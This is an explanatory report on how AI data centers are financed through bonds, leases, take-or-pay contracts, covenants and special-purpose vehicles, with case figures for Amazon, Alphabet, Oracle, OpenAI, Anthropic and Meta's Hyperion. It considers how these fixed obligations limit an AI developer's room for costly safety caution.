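# Debt, vendor financing and circular deals in AI infrastructure, and the room they leave for caution

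## How AI data centers are paid for

AI data centers are large buildings full of specialized chips that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. In the summer of 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent company, could still pay for its data centers with cash from its businesses. A year later, neither Alphabet nor Amazon could. Both now raise outside money, as do most of the companies building at this scale. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs had counted $296 billion of new debt from the largest AI builders by early November 2026, compared with the $250 billion it had forecast for the whole year. Some of the money for data centers comes from ordinary bonds, some through separate companies that exist only to own one set of buildings, and some through loans secured by the chips. Chipmakers also invest in their own customers or guarantee their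 bills. When a customer spends that support on the chipmaker's products, the arrangement is called a circular deal.

The financing matters for AI safety because an AI developer (a company that trains models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) that owes large fixed sums may not be able to afford to delay a model or pause training when something looks dangerous. Judging that risk requires knowing who owes what to whom, and when.

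### The funding chain

A data center's owner may borrow from a lender such as a pension fund or a bank, promising to repay the loan with interest over a number of years. The owner spends the money on land, a building, power equipment and chips, so a good part of it soon reaches a chipmaker such as Nvidia. A chipmaker that has simply sold its chips has then been paid, while the lender is still waiting for the owner to repay the loan. The owner waits for rent from a cloud company, the cloud company waits for fees from an AI developer, and the developer waits for people and businesses to pay to use its models.

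| Party | What it owns | What it owes | What it earns | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | The loan or bond | Money to its own savers or depositors | Interest | On fixed dates, over years |
| Data center owner | Land, building, power equipment, sometimes the chips | Interest and repayment to the lender | Rent | Regularly, once the building is ready |
| Chipmaker | Chip designs and stock | Payment to the factories that make its chips | The sale price | Around delivery, sometimes with a deposit beforehand |
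| Cloud company | Usually the chips, often the buildings too | Rent, and its own debts | Fees for computing | Monthly, for capacity that customers use or reserve |
| AI developer | Its models, and a right to use computing | Cloud fees and wages | Subscriptions and usage fees | Monthly, or as customers use the models |
| Paying customer | A right to use the model | The subscription or usage bill | Whatever the model's work is worth to it | Depends on its own business |

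The contracts that pay for an AI data center tend to be longer the closer they are to the lender. A subscriber can leave at the end of the month, while the AI developer may have signed for several years of computing and the building's owner may have borrowed for longer still. Suppose customers pay a developer $1.00, of which it owes 60 cents to a cloud company. The cloud company owes 30 of those cents in rent, and the building's owner owes 20 of the 30 to its lender. If customers' payments fall to 80 cents, all three debts stay the same, so a 20% fall in revenue halves what the developer has left for wages, research and everything else, from 40 cents to 20.

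Real companies rarely fit into one row. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. They typically own buildings and chips and rent out the computing. Alphabet also designs its own AI chips, sells some of them as complete systems, and trains the Gemini models. It has also promised to pay other companies' bills if their tenants or partners fail to. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $98.5 billion of these backstops and guarantees, for data centers and power equipment, in Alphabet's quarterly report to regulators. Amazon rents computing to AI developers and also owns shares in Anthropic.

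A neocloud is a younger company, such as CoreWeave, that rents out AI chips and depends on outside funding. The table puts neoclouds in the same row as hyperscalers, but they are in a weaker position because they have no advertising or retail business to cover their losses in a bad year. If a large tenant stops paying, a neocloud may be unable to pay its lenders, while a hyperscaler would have a disappointing quarter.

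### Basic credit terms

A company can raise money by selling part of itself (equity) or by borrowing (debt). An investor who pays $100 million for a tenth of the company receives a tenth of whatever it pays out to its owners, which may be nothing. A lender of $100 million is owed that amount plus interest, however well the company does. If the company doesn't pay, the lender can take it to court, whereas shareholders may have to accept poor returns for a long time.

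A bond is debt divided into pieces that investors can trade. One with a face value of $1,000 and a coupon, or yearly interest payment, of 5% pays $50 a year and returns the $1,000 on its final date. A bond's yield is the return a buyer earns at the price they pay, so it rises when the price falls. Someone who buys this bond for $950 a year before its final date collects $1,050, a yield of about 10.5%. Lenders measure small rate differences in basis points, each 0.01 of a percentage point. An increase from 5.00% to 5.25% is 25 basis points, which adds $250,000 a year in interest on a $100 million loan.

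A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, on a scale that commonly starts at AAA. Bonds rated BBB- or better are investment grade. Bonds rated lower are called high yield because they pay more interest. A weak borrower might pay 8% where a strong one pays 5%. Many insurers and pension funds limit how much high-yield debt they hold, so a borrower that loses its investment-grade rating also loses some of its lenders and has to pay a higher rate.

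A lease is a contract to use an asset, such as a building, in return for rent, and it can commit a company to payments as firmly as a loan. A tenant that agrees to pay $2 million a month for 15 years has committed to $360 million without borrowing anything. Collateral is property that the lender may take if the borrower stops paying. A $70 million loan against chips worth $100 million gives the lender a $30 million cushion, but chips lose value with age, so the cushion shrinks unless the borrower repays the loan at least as fast.

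AI companies already pay more to borrow than other companies do. On November 5, 2026, their investment-grade bonds yielded about 148 basis points more than US government bonds, compared with 77 for the rest of the market, according to BofA Global figures reported by MarketWatch. At those rates, the 71-basis-point gap adds $71 million a year in interest on every $10 billion of new borrowing. MarketWatch attributes the gap to the quantity of new bonds and to investors' worries about AI itself. It matters which reason dominates, because borrowing less for a while would ease a glut of bonds but not doubts about whether AI will earn enough to repay its debts.

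The debt is also becoming hard for bond investors to avoid. AI companies' share of the investment-grade corporate bond index rose from 2.73% at the start of 2025 to 5.14% in late October 2026, so ordinary bond funds now routinely lend to them. Credit analysts have begun to track AI-linked debt separately, according to The Information's *AI Data Center Debt Is Showing Up Everywhere*.

### Why borrowing grew

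Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in after running costs. Capital spending is what the company spends on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and the equipment inside them. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending. When it is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, up 29% from the previous twelve months. Its free cash flow over the same period was minus $42.4 billion. The earlier figures in the table come from Amazon's releases for 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026. The last column is the difference between the other two.

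| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Net spending on property and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $139.5bn | $11.2bn | $128.3bn |
| March 2026 | $148.5bn | $1.2bn | $147.3bn |
| June 2026 | $161.4bn | −$7.6bn | $169.0bn |
| September 2026 | $168.3bn | −$42.4bn | $210.7bn |

Cash from operations, in the second column, rose in every period, which doesn't suggest a business in trouble, but spending rose much faster. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026, Associated Press) reports that Amazon's capital spending was $128 billion in 2025, and that the company planned $200 billion for 2026 in February and raised the plan to $220 billion in July. The total includes robots and satellites, though Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said most of it goes to AI data centers.

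Amazon's borrowing costs have risen quickly but are still modest relative to its profit. Its quarterly interest expense rose in a year from $538 million to $1.7 billion, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026). Operating income, the profit from its main business, rose more slowly, from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion. It covered the interest about 17 times over in the 2026 quarter, down from about 32 times a year earlier.

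Net profit is a poor guide to how much cash a company has to pay for data centers. Amazon's second-quarter profit of $62.6 billion included $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, most of it from its investments in Anthropic. Such gains make shareholders richer on paper, but Amazon cannot use them to pay interest on its bonds unless it sells the investments or borrows against them.

Alphabet's figures for the quarter to September 2026 show the same gap. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports capital spending of $51.4 billion and operating cash flow of $42.3 billion. Capital spending had risen every quarter from $24.0 billion a year earlier. Part of the shortfall will not recur. It includes a $5.2 billion payment for a European fine, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Alphabet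 also put $3.2 billion into inventory as it prepared to sell more of its chips. Without those two items, free cash flow would have been close to balance, at about minus $0.6 billion. That would not have lasted, because Alphabet needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the final quarter to meet its plan for the year. Analysts expect its free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter that ends in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

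Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares in the quarter, together more than four times its shortfall. It ended September with $265.1 billion in cash and securities it could sell, so it could have covered the shortfall from savings but chose to keep them. For a company in that position, debt is partly a way to keep its options open. A neocloud that borrows because it has no other way to pay for its chips is in a different situation, even if the two loans look alike.

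Forecasters expect more of both kinds of borrowing. Goldman Sachs forecasts $440 billion of new hyperscaler debt in 2027, including debt from companies such as Meta and Oracle, and expects some borrowers to have easier access to the market than others. BofA Global estimates that all AI-related borrowing in credit markets will total about $685 billion in 2027, 31% more than in 2026. It expects almost all of the increase to come from private credit. Investment funds make these loans outside the public bond market, usually without a rating, so outsiders will find the debts harder to see.

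### Financial slack and the cost of caution

Financial slack is the cash, unused credit and cancelable spending that a firm can draw on without missing a payment. Alphabet's $265.1 billion counts as cash. Cancelable spending is easy to overestimate, because a company can't cancel planned spending once it has signed a contract for it. Rijo found that at the end of September Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, including chips, electricity and video rights, and another $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet begun. These payments are spread over many years, some of them after 2031, so it would be wrong to compare the total with one year's cash. But the commitments mean Alphabet can cut its future spending by less than its annual budget suggests.

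Costly caution is a safety measure that uses up a developer's money or time, such as delaying a release, pausing training or giving computing power to testing. To estimate how many months a firm can keep such a measure up, divide its slack by the monthly shortfall the measure causes. A developer with $6 billion of slack and a shortfall of $500 million a month can keep the measure up for a year. If it has also signed a contract that adds $500 million to its monthly bills, it can do so for only six months. These figures are upper limits, since lenders may step in before the money runs out. A developer that can afford to wait may also refuse to because a rival is close behind.

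The size of the shortfall depends on the precaution. If a company delays a release, most of the revenue arrives later as long as customers wait for the new model, but some is lost for good if they sign with a competitor. A company can also hold back part of a release. IBTimes UK reported that when Alphabet announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model in October 2026, it limited first access to a group of trusted cyber defenders because of the model's skill in cybersecurity. Alphabet therefore gave up sales to everyone else for the time being. Delays also cost the companies that resell a developer's models. Amazon sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its own cloud service, so a late release reaches Amazon's customers late too.

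A developer that pauses training still has to pay for any chips it rents, and any chips it owns continue to lose value. Rijo puts Alphabet's depreciation, the accounting charge for assets wearing out, at $8.4 billion for the quarter, or about $91 million a day. That figure covers all of Alphabet's property and equipment, only part of which is used for training. The loss from a pause can be much smaller than the rent or depreciation, because chips that are not training a model can often serve customers instead. Jassy told investors in October that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon could install new capacity. While computing is that scarce, a developer whose contract allows it can use paused chips for other work or rent them out. In a glut, it would be paying for idle chips when its revenue was likely to be weakest.

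More testing takes staff time and computing. A developer that spends $1 billion a month on computing and uses 5% of it for safety tests pays $50 million a month for them, plus salaries, and can budget for that a year ahead. Tests that run alongside training cost little more than this, but those that must finish before a release can delay it, and a few weeks of lost sales may cost more than the testing.

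## Payments that are due whatever the borrower earns

A fixed obligation is a payment a company owes by contract whatever it earns. Interest on a bond is the most familiar kind. AI companies also owe rent on data centers and minimum payments for computing, and these can be much larger than the interest. The harder an obligation is to escape, the more it limits a company in a bad year.

### From bonds to take-or-pay contracts

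The table starts with the obligations that are usually hardest to escape, but the wording of a particular contract can move an obligation up or down the order.

| Obligation | What can happen after a missed payment | Usual ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | After a grace period, often 30 days, bondholders can demand the whole principal at once | Repay early, or persuade a large share of the bondholders to accept new terms |
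| Bank loan | The bank can demand the whole loan and take any collateral | Ask a few lenders for more time, usually for a fee |
| Lease in force | The landlord can evict the tenant and sue for rent | Sublet the building, or pay the landlord to end the lease |
| Lease signed but not begun | Rent is usually not due yet, but the landlord can sue a tenant that backs out | Cancel if the building is late and the contract allows it, or find another tenant |
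| Take-or-pay contract | The supplier can cut off the service and sue for the rest of the minimum | Use or resell the capacity, or bargain with a supplier that wants to keep the customer |

Bonds are the hardest of these debts to renegotiate because their owners are numerous and scattered. A bank loan is just as legally binding, but a borrower in trouble can negotiate with a few bankers. Many bonds and loans also have a cross-default clause, which lets lenders demand early repayment if the borrower defaults on another debt. A missed payment of $50 million can then make billions of dollars fall due.

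A bankrupt company can get out of a lease more easily than a debt. Under US law it can give up a leased building, and the landlord can claim only between one and three years of future rent. A bondholder can claim the full principal, though either may recover less than they claim.

A take-or-pay contract requires a customer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. A developer that promises a cloud company at least $1 billion a year but uses only $700 million of computing still owes the other $300 million. Anthropic has signed such contracts with Google and Amazon. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in a draft prospectus that Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) describes.

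Take-or-pay contracts come last in the table because the supplier and customer usually want to keep doing business with each other. A cloud company may prefer spreading the payments over more years to suing one of its largest customers. But it doesn't have to agree to a longer schedule, and a strictly worded contract can be harder to get out of than an ordinary lease.

A developer that pauses training saves nothing on its computing bill once its use falls below the minimum it must pay for, but it can run safety tests on the spare capacity at no extra charge.

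### Covenants and coverage ratios

A covenant is a condition in a loan that the borrower must keep meeting, or the lender may act. Some covenants restrict what the borrower does, such as selling buildings or taking on more debt. Others set a financial minimum, which the lender typically checks every quarter. These minimums are common in bank loans and private credit but rare in investment-grade bonds, so two companies with equal debts can have very different amounts of freedom.

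One common test is the fixed-charge coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = cash available for fixed payments ÷ fixed payments due

For example, a developer might have $1.5 billion a quarter left after wages and other running costs, and owe $1 billion in interest, rent and minimum computing bills. Its coverage ratio is 1.5, and its loan covenant requires the ratio to stay above 1.2. If the developer delays a release for safety reasons and loses $400 million of revenue in the quarter, it has $1.1 billion left to pay $1 billion of bills. It can still pay everyone on time, but it has broken the covenant because its ratio has fallen to 1.1.

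The lender may now demand immediate repayment. More often it agrees to a waiver in return for something, such as a fee, a higher interest rate, more collateral or a limit on spending. In that quarter, the developer could have lost $500 million before it ran short of cash, but only $300 million before its lender gained a say in how it runs the business. Savings may not help, since many agreements count only cash received during the period. A lender that wants to count savings can write a separate covenant for them.

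Loan agreements also define fixed payments differently, and may or may not count rent and minimum computing bills. A published ratio is therefore little help in judging how close a company is to breaking a covenant unless its loan agreement is public too.

### What the Federal Reserve counted

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examined the debts and commitments behind AI data centers in its Financial Stability Report of November 13, 2026. None of the previous five editions had a section on the subject, according to *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Fed studied seven companies in detail: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The figure for their debt comes from a speech by Fed governor Michael Barr three days later.

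| What the Fed measured | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, by October | Over $680bn, compared with $130bn in all of 2023 |
| Share of investment-grade bonds issued by nonfinancial companies in 2026 | About 31%, compared with under 6% in 2023 |
| Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | Over $1.1tn |
| Debt on the seven companies' balance sheets | Expected to pass $800bn by the end of 2026 |
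| Leases the seven have signed but not begun | Over $1tn |
| The seven companies' take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | Over $2tn |
| Exposure of the largest US banks | Close to $1tn |

The Fed's $680 billion is more than twice Goldman Sachs's figure, partly because Goldman included only the largest AI builders. The 31% share covers only new bonds. AI companies' share of the investment-grade index is far lower because the index also includes bonds from earlier years.

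Accounts of the report differ on two of the larger figures. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) puts the leases at just under $1 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 and Lichtenberg puts them at just over, a difference too small to matter here. The $3 trillion that headlines gave as the total is more confusing. CNA's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026) includes debt in that figure, but Barr, whom Richter (2026) quotes at length in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*, applies it only to off-balance-sheet obligations, so the $800 billion of debt is additional.

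The credit-rating agency Moody's had already counted part of this for a smaller group, the five largest US hyperscalers. It found that they had $969 billion of lease commitments at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). About two-thirds of that, $662 billion, was for leases that had not yet begun.

The banks' $1 trillion of exposure includes loans to large technology companies and utilities as well as to data center developers, special-purpose companies and private credit funds. Many of those borrowers could repay even if AI fell short of expectations. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders tend to hold the riskier parts of data center debt.

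Barr said he was "less concerned about direct losses" because debt still pays for a limited part of the boom. He worried more that a fall in AI share prices would force hedge funds and other investors who had bought shares with borrowed money to sell at the same time. In the Fed's autumn survey of market contacts, 20 of the 23 respondents (87%) named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

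The Fed also compared the hyperscalers' spending and borrowing since 2020 with the telecom companies' from 1995 onward. The hyperscalers had not yet passed the levels of the telecom boom, but Barr expected that they might soon.

### Why the $3 trillion cannot be added to the debt

The Fed warned that the seven companies' $3 trillion of promises and $800 billion of debt are "not directly comparable", so the $3.8 trillion total does not measure what they owe.

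Part of the reason is timing. A dollar due in ten years is less of a burden than a dollar due today, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. Accountants therefore discount future payments, converting them into the sum that would cover them if invested now. A lease at $10 billion a year for 15 years totals $150 billion, but at a discount rate of 6%, its value today is about $97 billion. If the rent starts two years from now, the value falls to about $86 billion. Barr said companies generally give their off-balance-sheet figures before discounting, while those on the balance sheet are discounted, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*.

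The figures are also maximums. A residual value guarantee is a promise to make up the difference if an asset or lease is worth less than a stated minimum. A company that guarantees $10 billion for a set of chips pays $3 billion if they sell for $7 billion, and the full $10 billion only if they are worthless.

Companies also get something in return for their payments under take-or-pay contracts and leases. A company that pays $1 billion under a take-or-pay contract gets $1 billion of electricity or computing that it can use or perhaps sell. When it repays a bond, it gets nothing new, because it has already spent the money it borrowed.

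Finally, the total may count the same data center twice. Oracle rents data centers and sells computing capacity in them to customers including Meta. If Meta signs a take-or-pay contract with Oracle, and Oracle signs a lease to fulfill that contract, the total can include both commitments, even though Meta's payments are meant to cover Oracle's rent.

So the seven companies' real burden is well below $3.8 trillion in ordinary times. It would rise in a slump, because the guarantees depend on the same chip and data center prices and would cost the most when the companies' earnings were lowest. According to CNA, the Fed has warned that the companies' exposure to a downturn could be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets suggest.

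### Oracle

Oracle, long known for database software, now builds data centers for AI developers and has the least room for error of the seven. On August 31, 2026, it had $125.34 billion of borrowings, nearly twice its revenue for the previous fiscal year, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity* (2026). On the same date, it had also committed to $288 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026).

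The rating agency S&P lowered Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, in July. S&P expected Oracle to spend almost $42 billion more than its operating cash flow in the fiscal year to May 2027, according to the German market report *Oracle Anleihen* (2026). Moody's and Fitch each rate Oracle one grade higher, though Moody's has warned that it may lower its rating.

Oracle's cash flow looks stronger than it is because some customers have paid in advance. In the three months to August, Oracle spent $28.5 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets, while its operations brought in about $23.1 billion, leaving a shortfall of $5.4 billion. Prepayments made up $11.4 billion of the cash from operations. Oracle still has to deliver the computing those customers bought, and it won't be paid for it again. Without the prepayments, the shortfall would have been $16.8 billion.

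In November Oracle sold $10 billion of new bonds. The amounts and coupons below come from Oracle's (2026) announcement, and the last column is their product.

| Final year | Amount | Coupon | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2.00bn | 7.000% | $140.0m |
| 2031 | $1.75bn | 7.450% | $130.4m |
| 2033 | $2.25bn | 7.850% | $176.6m |
| 2037 | $2.50bn | 8.000% | $200.0m |
| 2046 | $1.50bn | 8.650% | $129.8m |
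| All five | $10.00bn | 7.77% on average | $776.8m |

Oracle can afford this interest, since its operating income was $6.7 billion in one quarter. The larger danger is that its older debts come due while rates are still this high. At 7.77%, interest on all $125.34 billion would be about $9.7 billion a year, almost half of the $20.6 billion of operating income Oracle reported for its last full fiscal year. Interest can't rise to that level quickly, because the bonds fall due over decades.

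Oracle expects its customers to cover these bills. By the end of August it had $664 billion of remaining performance obligations, or contracted sales it had yet to deliver. Bank of America analysts estimated in June that OpenAI accounted for more than half of the total, then $638 billion, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Oracle звітує про рекордний виторг та AI-контракти на 638 млрд дол* (2026). That would put OpenAI's share above $319 billion.

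If OpenAI paid late, Oracle would still have to pay its landlords and bondholders on time. Oracle has some protection, because customers have prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts, and it didn't have to borrow for those chips. It could also offer OpenAI's capacity to others while computing is scarce. But Oracle would struggle to find new customers for half of its order book at once, particularly if OpenAI was short of money because demand for AI had fallen.

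Oracle has also promised investors that it will stop raising money. In late October it told them it would need only another $20 billion through 2030, and within days it raised the full amount by selling $10 billion of shares along with the bonds. It expects free cash flow to turn positive in the six months that end in May 2028. Until then it must rely on savings, customers' payments and the money it has just raised, or break its promise. It has changed its plans before. In March it said it did not expect to sell any bonds in 2026 beyond those in its February plan, but the November bonds were not part of that plan.

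Oracle therefore has a strong interest in OpenAI's revenue arriving on schedule. Even if OpenAI could survive a delay by drawing on its own cash, the delay might still be a serious problem for Oracle if it held up OpenAI's payments.

### What OpenAI has signed

Investors can read Oracle's debts in its public filings, but OpenAI has published no comparable list. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*), so only regulators can read its prospectus. OpenAI has since put off the listing until 2027, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026). For now, outsiders have to use suppliers' statements and news reports to work out what OpenAI owes, and these sources mix three kinds of figure.

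A signed contract is the most solid of these obligations. Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock In Focus As Tech Giant Reportedly Launches Bond Offering* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle. Oracle has said it is raising money to meet "contracted demand" from customers including OpenAI. Neither company's announcements show how much OpenAI would owe if it used less computing than planned, so part of the $300 billion may not be a fixed obligation.

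Stargate, by contrast, is a plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centers. OpenAI expects to share the cost with Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, so the $500 billion should not be treated as OpenAI's debt. Nor should it be added to the Oracle contract, because Oracle is a partner in Stargate and the two figures may cover some of the same data centers.

Bank of America's estimate of more than $319 billion is an outside calculation covering the same relationship as the $300 billion contract. The two figures support each other, but adding them would count the same debt twice. A total that combines contracts, plans and estimates could easily be several hundred billion dollars too high.

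OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 raised $122 billion, about 40% of the value of its Oracle contract, and the company has other bills to pay. It must earn or raise most of the rest of the contract's value. In November 2025 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government should "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centers, though she later withdrew the remark.

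### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's obligations are much easier to examine because the company made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026, ahead of a listing planned for November 19. The table lists the commitments that Reuters found in the earlier, confidential version.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2bn | Not reported | Largely not, except in a default |
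| Google | $111.1bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | No, it pays for any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | No, on similar terms |
| xAI | Up to $84.5bn | Through 2029 | Largely yes, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |
| AMD | Over $20bn expected | Not reported | Not reported |

Together these come to about $518 billion. The four commitments that Anthropic largely can't cancel come to $413.7 billion, which matches the company's statement that about 80% of the total is non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The xAI contract shows that developers can buy flexibility, since in a crisis Anthropic could give notice and stop most of its payments to xAI within three months. By contrast, it would owe Google about $1.26 billion a month until 2033 if those payments were spread evenly.

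Later totals are higher. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion and warns that it combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Anthropic had blacked out its own total in the October filing, but Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives it as $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, with about half due through 2030. Arrangements without a fixed dollar amount account for another $150 billion to $175 billion. The $900.9 billion is the best figure for what Anthropic has signed, but the reports don't show how much of it Anthropic could cancel.

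Half of $900.9 billion, spread over the four and a quarter years to the end of 2030, is about $106 billion a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) separately estimated that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything.

Anthropic doesn't yet earn that much. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. Revenue would have to grow by more than half to cover the five deals, not counting wages. That is plausible, since revenue rose 45% in that quarter alone, but Anthropic has committed itself on the assumption that rapid growth will continue. According to Tom's Hardware, it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess that far in advance what customers will want.

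Anthropic also has a lot of financial slack. It held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If revenue levelled off at $67 billion a year and the five deals cost the full $103 billion, these savings would cover the $36 billion annual gap for more than three and a half years. Wages and other costs would shorten that considerably, but the listing could raise as much as $100 billion.

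On these numbers, a delay of a few months would not make Anthropic miss a payment in the near future. A long pause late in the decade could be much harder to afford, because more of the capacity will have arrived by then and the company may have spent its savings. Anthropic would also have to weigh the lost growth, which it needs to pay for what it has already ordered.

### Borrowing again in late 2026

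Few companies repay a large bond out of a single year's earnings. They usually sell a new bond to repay the old one. Refinancing risk is the risk that a loan falls due when new borrowing is expensive or unavailable. A company that replaces a $1 billion loan at 5% with one at 8% pays $80 million a year in interest instead of $50 million. If nobody will lend to it, it has to find the whole $1 billion, and it may go bankrupt even if its business is profitable.

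Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. Many of the new data centers will have only just started earning rent by then. The age of the chips could also make refinancing harder, because a lender in 2028 will consider a three-year-old chip's current value rather than its original price.

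Borrowing costs for AI companies rose during the autumn. A second German report, *Oracle Anleihe* (2026), cites Goldman Sachs data, reported by Reuters on September 22, that put yields on AI-related bonds about 115 basis points above US government bonds, compared with 78 for the investment-grade market as a whole. BofA Global's figure for AI companies on November 5 was 33 points higher than Goldman's, though the two banks may not count the same companies. Investors charged other borrowers about the same as before, which suggests they were worried about AI debt in particular.

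Oracle paid far more than the average AI borrower. Its shortest November bonds yielded about 240 basis points more than government bonds, and its longest about 335. The average high-yield bond yielded 348 basis points more than government bonds at the time, so investors priced Oracle's longest bonds almost as if it had already lost its investment-grade rating. Insurance against an Oracle default cost about $300,000 a year for every $10 million of bonds, roughly five times the price for Microsoft.

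AI explains only part of the 8.65% coupon. Ten-year US government bonds were yielding about 5.14%, and the government rate accounts for roughly three-fifths of the yield on Oracle's longest bonds. Any company that borrowed for 20 years in November 2026 would have paid a high rate by the standards of the early 2020s.

Oracle also had no trouble finding lenders. Orders for its $10 billion of bonds peaked at $38 billion. Shareholders were less receptive, and Oracle's shares fell 9% on the day it announced the two sales.

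Smaller and weaker companies had a harder time borrowing. iAfrica reports that some lenders became reluctant to add to their AI loans after a sell-off, and that some borrowers shelved planned bond sales. Barr said in his speech that companies with weaker credit had seen their cost of capital rise significantly in recent months and were turning from ordinary bonds to more complex loans secured on assets. Such a loan can keep a company going, but it gives the lender a claim on the chips or buildings, which leaves the company less to offer the next lender.

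The change has hardly affected the strongest borrowers. Long-dated bonds from Microsoft and Apple yielded about 6.1% in early November, compared with about 8.4% for an Oracle bond due in 2066. That difference comes to $23 million a year on $1 billion of debt. Alphabet has ample cash and still borrows by choice. Meta is a little less secure. S&P warned in late October that it might lower the company's AA- rating because it thought Meta had fewer ways than its rivals to make money from AI. Even after a cut, Meta would be rated several grades above Oracle.

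AI developers fall somewhere between these groups. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one grade below investment grade, and thezvi puts the yield on its junior debt, which it repays only after its other debts, at around 8.5%, close to what Oracle pays. But Anthropic can also sell shares to investors who expect it to grow quickly. As long as they keep buying, high bond yields are inconvenient for Anthropic but don't threaten it. They may hurt its suppliers more, and a cloud company that has to refinance at 8% has less reason to let a developer pay later.

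## Special-purpose companies that borrow to build data centers

A technology company can get a new data center without selling its own bonds if a separate company borrows the money and builds it. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company that exists only to own one set of assets and borrow against them. Builders of power stations and toll roads have used SPVs for decades. Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana used one for an AI data center on a far larger scale, and the project is unusually well documented.

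### How an SPV works

Suppose a company, called the sponsor, wants a data center that costs $1 billion. It registers a new company, the special-purpose vehicle (SPV), and puts in $100 million. An outside investor puts in another $100 million, and each receives half the shares. The SPV borrows the remaining $800 million from insurers and bond funds, buys the land and builds the data center. The sponsor then rents the building, and the SPV uses the rent to repay its lenders. Anything left over belongs to the two owners.

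The lenders take everything the SPV has as collateral, which usually means the land, the building, the bank accounts and the right to collect the rent. If the rent stops, they can seize the building and sell it. If it sells for $600 million, the lenders lose $200 million and the owners lose the $200 million they put in. The lenders can't claim the rest from the sponsor, because the sponsor didn't borrow the money. A sponsor with other businesses loses $100 million but keeps operating.

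The separation also protects the SPV if its sponsor goes bankrupt. The sponsor's other creditors can't normally take the building, because the SPV owns it. Lawyers call an SPV with this protection bankruptcy-remote. It typically keeps separate accounts, does no other business and takes on no unrelated debts.

Few lenders would lend $800 million against one building with one tenant on those terms alone. They ask the sponsor for promises, such as a long lease or a guarantee of the building's value, and each promise restores part of the claim on the sponsor that the SPV had removed. An SPV's debt can therefore be anything from a risky loan against a building to something close to a loan to the sponsor. The assets and the guarantor also vary. SpaceX's leasing vehicle owns chips, and Nvidia has guaranteed leases in Ohio on which OpenAI is the tenant.

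### Meta's Hyperion project

Hyperion is a campus of data centers that will draw about 2 gigawatts of power, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025). Meta (2025) announced in October that it would own 20% of the Hyperion venture and funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, would own 80%. They agreed to split the roughly $27 billion cost in the same proportions. Meta contributed land and half-finished buildings, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion in cash.

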